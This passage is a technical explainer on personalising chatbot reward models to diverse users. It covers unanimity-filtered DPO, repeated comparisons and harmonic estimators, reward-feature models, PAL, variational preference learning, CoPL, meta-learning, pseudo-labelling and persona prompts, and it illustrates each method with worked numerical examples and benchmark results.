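Suppose the developer knows the types of user and can get a label from each type on every item. Shirali and colleagues show that a simple change to DPO then leads to the policy with the highest average reward, given enough data. The developer keeps only the items on which all types agree, and multiplies the gap inside DPO's formula by the number of types.

The method works because of a property of the logistic function. If one type's gap between A and B is d, the odds that it picks A are e^d. When the types choose independently, the odds that they all pick A rather than all pick B are e raised to the sum of their gaps, which is the average gap times the number of types. For long and medium summaries in the earlier example, the three groups' gaps are 3, −1 and −1. Medium narrowly wins the pooled vote, with long getting 49.7%. But when all three groups agree,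 they pick long 73% of the time, and long does have the higher average reward. This happens because the group with the strong preference hardly ever votes for medium, while the other two vote for long fairly often.

All three groups agree on only 9.4% of those comparisons, so the developer would throw away more than nine labels in ten. Shirali and colleagues looked for a way to use the rest, but proved that if there are more than three types and each follows a Bradley–Terry model, any direct loss that reliably finds the best policy must discard every item on which the types disagree. A direct loss is one that uses the answers only through the probabilities that the new chatbot and the reference chatbot give them. The odds calculation suggests why these items must be discarded. If one type dissents, the odds of that split against its exact reverse depend on the sum of the gaps with the dissenter's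 gap subtracted instead of added. The chatbot's probabilities represent only the average gap, and that sum can't be recovered from the average.

This method produced the gains of about four percentage points reported earlier. For each pair, the researchers kept drawing labels from their three simulated types until all three agreed, and they did not account for the expense of the extra labels. At a 9.4% rate of agreement, one agreed label would take about 32 draws on average. The experiment therefore shows what agreed labels are worth when labelling is free, but not that a developer with a fixed budget should collect them. The method would also work only if real people sometimes changed their answers, because two types who always disagreed would never produce a usable label.

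Developers can avoid the waste by giving up direct training and instead fitting a reward model for each type on all of that type's labels, averaging the scores, relabeling the data with the averages and then running ordinary DPO. Shirali and colleagues recommend this where feasible, although it takes more training and storage and needs enough labels to learn each type's rewards.

Comparisons do not reveal a type's overall level of reward, even when every type's choices are known perfectly. Raising that level does not change which answer has the highest average reward, but it can change which type is worst off, and therefore which answer is best for the worst-off type. Shirali and colleagues therefore argue that comparisons alone support only weighted averages of people's rewards. Protecting the worst-off would require other evidence about how well off each type is.

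### Rankings of three options

Repeats and linked labels both require the developer to know that two answers came from the same person. A ranking of three options gives several linked comparisons at once. Saravanan and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis showed in 2025 that, within the family of models the three studied, pairwise choices cannot identify the different preferences hidden in a population, but rankings or other three-way responses can.

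Asking each person once to pick a favourite from three options can reveal disagreement that doesn't show up in pairwise vote shares. Suppose half of users score answers A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them at −2, 0 and 2. Every pair then splits 50–50 overall, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Now suppose people pick a favourite from all three, choosing each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its score, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to larger sets. B would be the favourite of 33% of an indifferent population but only 12% of the divided one, where every user scores another option higher.

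This conclusion depends on what we assume about how one person chooses. Suppose everyone is alike, and each person wants A most on some days and C most on others. Their rankings would match those of the divided population, and only asking the same people again on another day would distinguish the two populations. Three-way rankings can therefore identify the groups once the developer has reason to think that the differences last. Saravanan and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary for this reason.

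### How many repeats recover average utility

Repeats can also show how strongly each person prefers something, which single votes cannot. Aiyer and Shao ask how many times people must repeat a comparison on the same task before a developer can rank options by average utility. Let Δ be the smallest difference in average utility between any two options. They prove that the number of repeats must grow in proportion to ln(1/Δ), and give three methods that need no more than that. Reducing Δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the requirement. The most obvious method is to estimate each person's utility gap separately and average the estimates. With this method, the number of repeats grows at least in proportion to 1/Δ², so the same reduction in Δ multiplies it by 10,000.

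The obvious method does badly because it underestimates strong preferences. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so no true gap can exceed 1, and the method cuts any larger estimate down to 1. If someone's true gap is 1, random errors can only lower the estimate, so they don't cancel out. With β at 1, the estimate for such a person averages 0.56 after three repeats and 0.74 after ten. Adding more people doesn't reduce this bias, because it is the same for everyone with the same gap.

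One of the better methods uses harmonic numbers. They avoid the infinite estimates that the usual logarithm of wins over losses gives when one option wins every time. If A wins W of d comparisons, Aiyer and Shao replace the logarithm with H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. Three wins in three comparisons then give 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83, and two wins in three give 0.5. These values look arbitrary, but they have a useful average. If p is the person's probability of choosing A, the true log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) equal the infinite sum

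(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

On average, the harmonic estimate equals the first d terms of this sum. The missing terms shrink geometrically, so each extra repeat removes a roughly constant fraction of the remaining error. For the person whose true gap is 1, the average estimate is 0.82 after three repeats and 0.99 after ten.

The difference matters most when a minority with strong preferences faces a majority with mild ones. In one of Aiyer and Shao's simulated populations, 34% of cases favour one model by 1 and 66% favour its rival by 0.49, which gives the first model a lead of 0.015 in average utility. With four repeats per case and unlimited cases, the obvious method would put the first model behind by 0.015, while the harmonic method would put it ahead by 0.001. Detecting a lead that small would take a very large number of cases, but a few more repeats per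 case would make it larger.

No method can avoid the logarithmic requirement. The probability of any sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so d repeats can reveal only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. The gap in utility is a logarithm, which no polynomial matches exactly. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations with the same d averages but opposite rankings by average utility. The differences in average utility between such populations must shrink exponentially as d grows.

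Another of their methods keeps the typical number of repeats very low by choosing at random how many times to repeat each comparison. It usually stops after one or two, and gives more weight to the rare longer runs to make up for those it cut short. In a simulation, the average number of comparisons per case stayed between 1 and 2.24 as Δ fell from 0.06 to 0.002, though some people would have to answer many more times than that. The number of cases needed grows in proportion to 1/Δ² under both this method and the harmonic one, so a close ranking still needs a very large sample. All these methods also treat β as known and the same for everyone, so they count a more decisive person's preferences as stronger.

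### When people remember their answers

Saravanan et al. and Aiyer and Shao both assume that a person's repeated answers are independent, like separate tosses of the same weighted coin. But people who recognise a question may remember their earlier answer and repeat it, to save effort or to seem consistent. Both groups simulated all the repeats, so neither tested the assumption on people.

If people remember their earlier answers, noise can look like persistent disagreement. In the population where everyone wavers, true persistent disagreement is zero and people should contradict themselves half the time. But if they copy their earlier answer 70% of the time, they will contradict themselves only 15% of the time. The developer would then calculate a τ of 0.70, as in the example above, and might start personalising for two camps that don't exist.

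When people copy their earlier answers, repeated questions can be worthless for estimating average utility. If everyone gives their first answer d times, the harmonic estimate is H(d) for each person who chose A and −H(d) for each who chose B. Its average is H(d) times the winning margin in a single vote, so it ranks the options just as one vote per person would. A developer who treated the repeats as independent answers would multiply the cost of the data without correcting the error that the repeats were meant to fix.

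After a longer wait between repeats, people are less likely to remember their first answer, but their preferences may also have changed. The ten people described earlier, who repeated their comparisons after three days, preferred the same answer 68% of the time, so they were not simply copying. We can't tell from that figure how many of the matching answers came from memory, or how many of the changed answers came from a change of mind. Developers can disguise a repeat by swapping the order of the answers or placing it among other questions, which should reduce copying without a long wait.

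When linked labels are on different questions, as in the variance correction, people can't copy an earlier answer from memory. But the labels can still share a temporary cause. If Amir answers two questions on his phone within ten minutes, he may choose the shorter answer both times because the screen is small, and his choices will look like a lasting preference for short answers. Collecting the two labels on different days would reduce that risk, but most people who vote on chatbots never come back.

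## Describing each user by a few numbers learned from other users

A developer can learn more about Amir without asking him to vote again, by using patterns in other people's preferences. If most people who pick short explanations also pick short recipes, his vote on the mortgage answers is evidence about what he wants from a recipe. Several methods learn these patterns from many people's judgements and store them as a small set of shared features, each scoring one aspect of an answer. To personalise the model for a new user, the developer then needs only a user vector, which gives that person's weight on each feature.

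### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call this design a reward-feature model. User u's reward for answer y to question q is

R_u(q, y) = w₁φ₁(q, y) + w₂φ₂(q, y) + … + w_dφ_d(q, y),

where the features φ₁ to φ_d are the same for everyone and the weights w₁ to w_d make up u's vector. A language model computes the features from the text. The gap between two answers' rewards goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as usual, so the only change from a pooled reward model is that the score depends on who is choosing.

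Training learns the features and the raters' vectors together. The developer needs to know which judgements came from the same rater, but not who that rater is. If a rater picks A over B when the model predicted B, training moves the rater's vector towards the features on which A scores higher, and changes the language model so that A scores higher on the features this rater values. Training keeps a feature if it helps to predict many raters' choices. When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the language model and fits only the d weights to that user's judgements. This is logistic regression, which a computer can solve quickly without getting stuck on a poor solution. Two other groups proposed the same architecture at about the same time, under the names LoRe and PReF.

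Nobody has to specify the features, and they may not match qualities that people have words for. The predictions stay the same if we double a feature's values and halve every user's weight on it, or if we replace two features with two blends of them and adjust the weights to match.

Keeping the raters separate during training matters a great deal. Barreto and colleagues also took an ordinary pooled reward model and refitted only its last layer to each new user. With ten judgements per user, this predicted choices no better than the pooled model. A likely reason is that when half the raters like a feature and half dislike it, their votes cancel out in pooled training, so the model never learns the feature and refitting the last layer cannot reweight it.

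### One choice and three possible users

Suppose the model has learned two features from its training users, ease of reading and completeness, and that these users fall into three equally common types. The first type has weights (2, 0) and cares only about ease of reading, the second has weights (0, 2) and cares only about completeness, and the third has weights (1, 1). Amir is a new user, so the model starts by giving each type a probability of one third. He then picks answer A over answer B, where A is one unit higher on ease of reading and one unit lower on completeness.

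| Weights | Reward gap, A minus B | Chance of picking A | Probability after Amir picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 88% | 59% |
| (0, 2) | −2 | 12% | 8% |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 50% | 33% |

The last column is each type's starting probability multiplied by its chance of picking A, rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. For the first type this gives 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12 + 0.50), or 59%. After one vote, it is unlikely that Amir cares only about completeness, but there is still a one-in-three chance that he values both qualities equally and picked A at random.

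The average of the three vectors, weighted by these probabilities, is (1.5, 0.5), which the developer could use as Amir's vector. If the developer had fitted Amir's weights to his vote alone, they would have grown without limit, just as a single vote implied an infinite gap between two answers. His one vote is usable because the developer has a list of plausible vectors learned from other users, though the result can only be as good as that list.

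### Ideal points and prototypes

Linear weights imply that someone who likes a feature always wants more of it. If Beth has a positive weight on length, she prefers a 900-word explanation to a 400-word one. The ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950, avoids this. It places users and answers in the same space, and each user prefers the answer nearer to their own point. If Beth's ideal length is 400 words, she prefers 400 words to 100, and 100 to 900.

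The two forms are closely related. If x is an answer's length and a is the user's ideal length, the reward is −(x − a)², which equals −x² + 2ax − a². The a² term is the same for every answer, so it cancels in any comparison. This leaves a linear reward with two features, x² and x. The weight on x² is −1 for everyone, and the weight on x is 2a, which depends on the user.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies ideal points to reward models for text and images. A neural network places the outputs in a space where distance reflects how similar people find them. To reduce how many judgements each person must give, PAL describes every user as a mixture of K prototypes, which are imaginary users whose ideal points the model learns from everyone's data. The mixing weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so with two prototypes a single number describes a new user. In a second version,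 the ideal point also depends on the question, so the same person can want a short answer to one question and a long answer to another.

### Accuracy after ten or twenty judgements

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with simulated users. Most users preferred the longer summary and the rest preferred the shorter one. With ten judgements from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of their other choices, compared with 92.8% for users in the training data. With 20 judgements, it did about as well for new users as for those it was trained on. A pooled model trained with DPO reached only 55.4% for new users. A personalised version of DPO, by Xinyu Li and colleagues, scored 91% for training users but about 55% for new ones, because it treats all new users alike. These results show that adapting to new users helps, but not that PAL adapts better than other methods.

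This was an easy test, because the users differed in one visible quality and PAL had two prototypes, so ten judgements had to determine only one number per user. Barreto and colleagues ran a harder test. They computed 13 features of each answer, such as its length and number of adverbs, and simulated users who liked or disliked each feature, which gave 8,192 possible users. The model was not given these features and had to learn its own from the raters' choices. With 32 learned features and ten judgements per person, it predicted the choices of 500 new users with about 70% accuracy. Thirty judgements were enough for it to adapt well, and more helped only slightly. Non-linear versions did poorly with ten judgements, probably because they had too many parameters to fit.

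The same researchers checked whether better predictions led to better answers. They generated 40 answers to each test question and had the adapted model and a pooled model each pick the best one for a given user. The simulated users preferred the adapted model's pick more often, and its advantage grew with the number of answers to choose from.

Neither result shows how well a user vector describes a real person. As a step towards testing this, Barreto and colleagues used publicly available reward models, each trained on human preferences, as stand-ins for users. They trained the reward-feature model on all but one of these stand-ins, then adapted it to the remaining one with 50 judgements. It matched or beat the pooled model in most cases, on data from which the researchers had removed examples with little disagreement.

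On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated images, Chen and colleagues' model, PAL, beat earlier reward models even with a single prototype, so the improvement did not depend on personalisation. They suggest that strict labelling instructions can make raters in such datasets appear to have similar preferences. When they added red or blue filters to the images and simulated two groups of users, one preferring each colour, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a pooled model.

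### Finding the vector in one pass

PAL and the reward-feature model find a new user's vector by optimisation, adjusting the weights repeatedly until they fit the judgements. An encoder, which is a neural network that reads the judgements and outputs the vector directly, can do this in one pass. In 2024, Poddar, Wan and colleagues, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, proposed an encoder that outputs a normal distribution over possible vectors, so that it also expresses how uncertain the estimate is. During training, the method draws a vector from this distribution and feeds it to the reward model along with each answer. It then maximises

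the average log-probability of the user's choices − the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior.

The prior is the distribution the method uses for a user who has given no judgements. The first term favours vectors that help predict the user's choices. The second term stops the encoder from giving each user an extremely narrow distribution that fits only the judgements it was given.

Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of the learned rewards varied widely with the user vector, which makes it harder to train one chatbot for everyone. They therefore replaced each reward with a number between 0 and 1, the average probability that the user would prefer that answer to the others. This number amounts to the answer's Borda score for that one user.

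When each user gives few judgements, the encoder may learn to ignore them. A few judgements improve the predictions only slightly, but training penalises every distribution that differs from the prior. The best trade-off can then be to output the prior for everyone, so the vectors carry no information about individual users and the reward model learns to disregard them. Researchers call this posterior collapse, and the result is effectively a pooled model.

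In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) cite work by Gihoon Kim and Euntai Kim for the claim that variational preference learning suffers from posterior collapse when feedback is sparse. Poddar and colleagues, who developed the method, had reported gains of 10–25% over existing methods, but in Lee and colleagues' tests it predicted new users' choices less accurately than a pooled model on all three benchmarks. Collapse could explain why the gains disappeared, but it would not by itself explain why the method did worse than the pooled model.

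Lee and colleagues' own method, variational reward factorisation, combines an encoder with the linear form. The encoder turns each judgement into a normal distribution over the user's position and multiplies these distributions, so clearer judgements count for more. If one judgement puts a coordinate at 1 with a variance of 0.5, and another puts it at −0.5 with a variance of 2, the combined estimate is 0.7 with a variance of 0.4. The method then compares the result with a set of learned prototypes and gives more weight to the nearer ones. The prior is a mixture of these prototypes, so a user's estimated position can be near any of them without a large penalty. Replacing the mixture with a single normal distribution reduced accuracy for new users on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users, from 95.1% to 91.4%.

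The method also makes less confident predictions when the prototypes disagree. If the three types in the example with Amir are the prototypes, with weights of 59%, 8% and 33%, their reward gaps between A and B are 2, −2 and 0. The weighted average of these gaps is 1.02 and their variance is 1.64. Using only the average gap, the model would predict a 73% chance that Amir picks a similar answer next time. Lee and colleagues divide the average gap by √(1 + π × variance/8), which lowers the prediction to 69%. Averaging the three types' own probabilities also gives 69%.

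On PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with chatbots, the method's largest lead over PAL, its closest competitor, was 1.9 percentage points, when each new user had given only one judgement. Its probabilities were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a pooled model. Excluding the time the language model takes to process the judgements, finding a user's weights took 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for the methods that use optimisation. For a million users, that is about ten minutes instead of a day or more.

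The encoder reads each judgement separately, so the reported uncertainty about the user's position is no higher when two judgements contradict each other than when two equally clear ones agree. In the example with the coordinate, the combined variance would still be 0.4 if both judgements had put it at 1.

### How many judgements the theory requires

To locate a user's ideal point, a model needs a way to measure distance. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where all users share one metric, which determines how much each of d features counts and how the features interact. The metric has d(d + 1)/2 unknown numbers, and each ideal point has d. In an idealised setting where every comparison shows exactly how much nearer one item is than another to the user's ideal point, a single user would need to make d(d + 1)/2 + d comparisons. With N users, the average per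 user falls to d + d(d + 1)/(2N).

With ten features, for example, one user alone needs 65 comparisons, but 100 users need an average of 10.55 each. Adding more users can't bring this below ten, because each comparison gives one equation about a user's ten unknown coordinates, and nine equations can't determine all ten.

Real choices show only which option someone prefers, and they are noisy. Canal and colleagues prove that, with d features and N users, about d + d²/N such judgements per user are enough, up to constants and logarithmic factors, so sharing the metric similarly reduces the number each user must provide. If only r independent combinations of the features affect distance, the number falls to around r per user. They prove this only when the number of users grows at least as fast as d², but they expect growth in proportion to d to be enough.

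They also tested shared metrics, which assume that everyone perceives colours alike, on 48 people's preferences among 37 colours. Each colour was described by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. With fewer than 20 pairs per person, a shared metric predicted choices slightly better than separate ones. Separate metrics did better with many more pairs, when there was enough data to learn how individuals differ.

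A language model may represent a text with thousands of numbers, so even d judgements per user would be far too many. Prototypes reduce this further. For a simplified version of PAL with D-dimensional representations, Chen and colleagues prove that the judgements needed per user grow with K, the number of prototypes, instead of D, provided that the number of training users is at least of order D². Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the extra error for new users is at most

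√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m),

where N is the number of training users and m is the number of judgements from the new user. Quadrupling m halves the second term but does nothing to the first, which falls only when the developer recruits more training users.

Barreto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about collecting training data. They bound the difference between a model's average loss on the data and its average loss across the population, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the loss has a variance of 0.04 within each rater and 0.01 between raters' averages. With ten judgements from each of 100 raters, the difference is at most 0.047 with 95% confidence. Unlimited judgements from the same 100 people would lower this bound only to 0.042, but one judgement from each of 1,000 people would lower it to 0.020.

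For a fixed number of judgements, the bound therefore favours as many raters as possible. However, this version applies to a model chosen in advance, so it doesn't count the judgements needed to learn each rater's vector. To learn these vectors, developers need many raters and at least a few judgements from each.

A person may also care about only a few of the features. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) shows that if only k of d features matter, but nobody knows which, the lowest achievable error after n judgements falls from around d/n to around k × ln(d/k)/n. With 1,000 features of which ten matter, k × ln(d/k) is about 46, so the same error takes roughly 22 times fewer judgements, constants aside. Checking every set of ten features would take far too long, but a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them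 to zero, does nearly as well under some conditions on the data.

Yao and colleagues prove this for a single reward function with known features. That function could describe one user, but the proof does not cover a population whose members care about different features, which have to be discovered from their combined feedback. Even 46 judgements are far more than most visitors to Chatbot Arena give.

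### Borrowing vectors from similar users

When users fall into a few groups, a developer can assign each new user to one group and use that group's reward model. This can take very few judgements. If one group has a reward gap of 2 on each of three pairs and the other has a gap of −2, the majority of a user's three choices identifies the right group 96% of the time. Finding the groups during training is harder, because people who give few judgements rarely judge the same things.

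*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with data from 10,000 simulated users, who each judged eight or 16 pairs of answers out of 25,993. With eight judgements each, two users have about a 1 in 400 chance of sharing a pair. CoPL connects users through a graph that links each user to the answers they preferred and the answers they rejected. A neural network updates each user's vector from the vectors of those answers, and each answer's vector from the vectors of the users who judged it. After several rounds, information can pass between Amir and Beth even if they judged no pair in common, as long as other users link them.

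To place a new user, CoPL finds training users who preferred at least one of the same answers and averages their vectors, giving more weight to those that better predict the new user's choices. With the method's temperature set to 1, this is the same calculation as in the three-user example, with training users in place of the three types. A training user whose vector gives each of eight choices by the new user a 90% probability then counts 110 times as much as one whose vector gives each 50%.

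With four groups and 16 judgements per person, CoPL predicted new users' choices with 61.6% accuracy, against 57.1% for PAL, 55.7% for a pooled model and 54.0% for variational preference learning. Using a separate reward model for each group, with every user's group known, gave 61.3%, so knowing more about the new users would have helped little. CoPL's weak point seems to have been judging unfamiliar text. Its graph network predicted the training users' choices on held-back pairs with 90% accuracy, but the language model that scores new answers was only 62.6% accurate for the same users. Choi and colleagues suggest that a larger language model would pick up more of the subtle differences between answers.

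A model that fails to personalise can still have an overall accuracy close to that of one that succeeds. In the version with two groups, the pooled model scored 61.8% and CoPL 63.8%, but the pooled model was right on 74.5% of the pairs on which the groups agreed and only 49.9% of those on which they disagreed, which is no better than chance. Variational preference learning scored 72.7% and 50.3%, as expected from a collapsed encoder, though the other personalised methods that Choi and colleagues compared with CoPL also did poorly on the disputed pairs. CoPL was nearly as accurate on those pairs as the separate group models. However, these groups are much simpler than real ones, because everyone in a group has the same preferences.

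### People unlike the training users

All these methods describe a new user in terms learned from earlier users, so they can fail for someone whose values lie outside the range of the training data. Suppose Carla wants terse technical notes, and her weights on ease of reading and completeness are both −1. If one answer scores one unit higher than another on both features, each of the three types in the earlier example, and any mixture of them, would pick it 88% of the time, but Carla would pick it only 12% of the time.

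A model that describes Carla as a mixture of those types will make this mistake no matter how many judgements she gives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL with a fixed set of prototypes will not generalise to people outside the prototypes' convex hull, the region that mixtures can reach. The reward-feature model allows any weights, including negative ones, so it could learn Carla's preferences from her judgements. It needs more judgements than a model with two or three prototypes because it has more weights to fit.

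Free weights do not help when the model lacks the relevant feature. Suppose Dina avoids paying interest for religious reasons and wants answers about mortgages to mention alternatives. If this preference never affected the training users' choices, nothing in the training data would have led the model to learn a feature for it. The method will still return a vector for Dina, based on whatever else her chosen answers had in common, such as their length. In variational reward factorisation, each further judgement also reduces the reported uncertainty about her vector, even though the model cannot represent what she wants.

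Most of the tests above do not check for this failure. Barreto and colleagues' 500 new users had new combinations of the same 13 likes and dislikes as the raters, and Choi and colleagues' new users belonged to the same groups as the training users. The guarantees for new users also assume that those users come from the same population as the people in the training data. A developer who recruits raters from one country and then offers the chatbot worldwide cannot rely on these guarantees.

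Recruiting a wider range of raters would make missing features less likely. Barreto and colleagues also suggest that developers could add features such as factual accuracy by hand, but this works only for qualities that someone thinks to include. Chen and colleagues propose learning new prototypes as new users arrive. Dina's ten judgements would probably be too few to define a new prototype, so the model might not serve her well until enough people with similar preferences had used it.

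## Adapting a model to one user through updates, examples or a written profile

A user vector draws on features learned from other raters. It fails for someone like Dina because none of those features covers her main concern. Researchers have tried to add information by choosing a better starting point for each user's weights, using answers that nobody has judged, and drawing on what language models have learned about people from text.

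### Training a starting point

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each user weights on shared features, as the reward-feature model does, but also trains the starting values of those weights. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, uses meta-learning, which treats each user as a small learning task and trains a model to do well after it has adapted. For each training user, the method starts from the shared starting values and takes one gradient step, a small change in the direction that most improves the fit, using a tenth of that user's judgements. It then measures how well the adapted weights predict the other nine tenths, and adjusts the starting values and the features to improve those predictions. To fit a new user's weights, the method takes one or a few such steps from the trained starting values.

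Amir's vote on the mortgage answers shows why the starting weights matter. He picked A, which is one unit easier to read and one unit less complete. From starting weights of (1, 1), the model gives A a 50% chance, and a gradient step of size 1 moves his weights to (1.5, 0.5), which matches the average of the three types of user in the previous section. From (0, 0), the same step would give (0.5, −0.5), implying that he dislikes complete answers. His one vote fits both results, but only the first is plausible given what other users want.

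Some users remain hard to predict after the step, and ordinary training may do little for them because the average is easier to improve through other users. Cai and colleagues therefore multiply each user's loss L, the penalty for poor predictions on the held-back judgements, by σ((L − τ)/0.5), where σ is the logistic function and τ is the median loss in the current batch of users. With losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2, the median is 0.6 and the weights are 0.31, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.77. The hardest user's loss, already the largest, gets about two and a half times the weight of the easiest user's.

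On PRISM, the method predicted new users' choices with 64.9% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for a pooled model and 64.5% for the best competing method. On summaries of Reddit posts, it scored 69.0%, compared with 67.8% for the pooled model and 68.6% for the best competitor. With a newer pretrained reward model, the method scored 65.2% and 69.6%, but most of the competitors used the older one. Most of the benefit came from using meta-learning to train the starting point. Without it, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below the pooled model, while removing the extra weight on hard users lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

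The extra weight also did little for the users it was meant to help. Accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new users rose from 37.2% to 37.9%. Both figures are below chance, but bad luck could explain much of the shortfall. If the model were right 65% of the time for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would average about 37%. A high loss can come from unusual preferences or from careless answers, and the weighting treats both the same. When Cai and colleagues concentrated training on the hardest tenth of each batch instead of the hardest half, accuracy fell overall and for the worst-predicted users.

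### Guessing labels for unjudged answers

Chatbots can write many more answers than people can judge. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplements each user's labels with a shared pool of unlabelled chatbot answers. Each answer is to a different question, with no alternative to compare it with. The method guesses which answers a given user would like and trains on those guesses, so the same answer can count as liked for one user and disliked for another.

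An ordinary reward model cannot make these guesses reliably because the Bradley–Terry model fixes only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same question. It might score Amir's chosen and rejected mortgage answers 101 and 100, and his chosen and rejected recipe answers 1 and 0. This ranks both pairs correctly, but the mortgage answer he rejected scores far above the recipe he chose, so no single cut-off separates what he likes from what he doesn't. PerSPL adds a small penalty on the square of each pair's average score, which pulls the average towards zero. If the pairs were fully centred, both would score 0.5 and −0.5, with the gaps unchanged.

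The method then proceeds in rounds:

1. It trains the reward model on the real comparisons alone.
2. For each user, it fits a rising curve that converts a score into the probability that an answer with that score is one the user chose.
3. It labels an unjudged answer as liked if this probability is above a threshold, such as 0.8, and as disliked if it is below one minus the threshold. It leaves out the rest.
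4. It restarts the reward model from random weights, trains it on the real and guessed labels together, and makes new guesses.

Wrong guesses could reinforce themselves. If Amir's few labels suggest that he always wants short answers, the method may label hundreds of short answers as liked, and the next model will learn the mistake from hundreds of labels instead of a few. PerSPL limits this by keeping the real comparisons in every round, fitting the curves only to them, and discarding the previous model's weights. The threshold may offer less protection. If all of a user's chosen answers score above all the rejected ones, which can happen with a dozen comparisons, the curve jumps from 0 to 1 and almost no guess counts as uncertain. In Xu and colleagues' tests, lowering the threshold to 0.5, which let the method label nearly everything, reduced accuracy by only 0.19 percentage points.

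Without the centring penalty, bad guesses about unjudged answers lowered accuracy for training users by 2.9 to 6.5 points, depending on the dataset. With the penalty, adding the same answers raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. For new users, the gains were between 0 and 0.6 points, and the researchers could rule out a gain of zero in only one of four settings. The method still had the highest accuracy in the full comparison. Among 38 unusually active Chatbot Arena users, it reached 81.0% for new users with 12 labels each, compared with 78.1% for a pooled model.

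PerSPL still outperformed Meta Reward Modeling when Xu and colleagues reversed up to half of the labels at random. Random errors tend to cancel out, though, so this test is weak evidence of how PerSPL would handle a consistent misreading of one person, the kind of error most likely to reinforce itself. With simulated users and a fifth of the labels reversed, unjudged answers added 3.2 points when they came from the same language models as the judged ones, but only 0.7 when they all came from other models.

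### Putting a user's choices in the prompt

A language model can also adapt without changing its weights. The developer puts a few of the user's past choices in the prompt, before the new question, and the model infers from them what kind of answer to give. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to do this well. In each training step, the model reads several choices by one user and then trains on another pair of answers judged by the same user, much as in DPO. This is also meta-learning, but the model only has to read the examples to adapt to a new user.

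Training of this kind needs many users with several choices each, so the researchers simulated people making more than a million choices. In their general question-answering test, they created 1,500 personas from combinations of age, location and gender. These short descriptions left many preferences open, so a persona might prefer vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. Whenever a description did not settle a choice, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a line to the description so that the persona would choose the same way next time. This reduced the entropy of the choices, a measure of their unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13. A coin toss has an entropy of 0.69, and 0.13 corresponds to making the same choice about 97% of the time. In the three-day repeat test described earlier, real people made the same choice 68% of the time.

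A language model playing the simulated users preferred the adapted model's answers to the original model's 82.6% of the time. When the original model was given the same examples without further training, its answers were preferred 63.2% of the time. In another version, the model first writes a description of the user from the examples and then uses it to answer. Its answers were preferred 90.3% of the time, compared with 90.9% when the original model was given the true description. But the simulated choices were generated from written descriptions, so the test favours a method that tries to recover one, and real people's preferences may not fit into a paragraph.

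Singh and colleagues also tested the method on 50 real people, who labelled some pairs and then compared answers to 11 new questions. They preferred the personalised answer to the original model's answer 68% of the time, and to the answer from a model trained to imitate varied answers 72% of the time. Personalisation may account for only part of this preference. With simulated users, a model trained on preferences without the personal examples won 72.4% of comparisons against the original model, and the human study did not include that version.

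### Writing a profile from the choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing language model to write a persona, a short profile of the user, from five to 15 comparisons, rather than training a model to read choices. The model first guesses which answer the user chose in each comparison and explains why, knowing nothing else about the user. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this ten times with random subsets of the choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user. The model then turns these explanations into a persona. In ten further trials, the method looks for the past choices that are most useful as examples alongside the persona.

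An explanation for a user's preference can predict a vote correctly and still be wrong. Amir might want short answers because he is new to mortgages or because he already knows the basics. Both explanations predict the same vote on the mortgage answers, but they call for different answers to his next question. Checking them against a handful of his other votes may not show which is right.

Ryan and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately with two sizes of Meta's Llama model. The table shows the percentage of choices each version predicted correctly. "Demographics" means the prompt included the details PRISM's participants gave about themselves.

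| Prompt contains | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Demographics | – | – | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| Persona only | 57.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Examples only | 55.1 | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Persona and examples | 57.9 | 62.0 | 53.3 | 57.0 |

The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only comparisons on which five other models disagreed. The margins of error are about four points for Arena and 1.2 for PRISM. With the larger model, the examples produced all the gain, and a persona alone did no better than an empty prompt. The smaller model benefited more from personas, especially when it wrote them with instructions refined by the larger model. Those instructions raised the full method's scores to 61.6% on Arena and 55.2% on PRISM.

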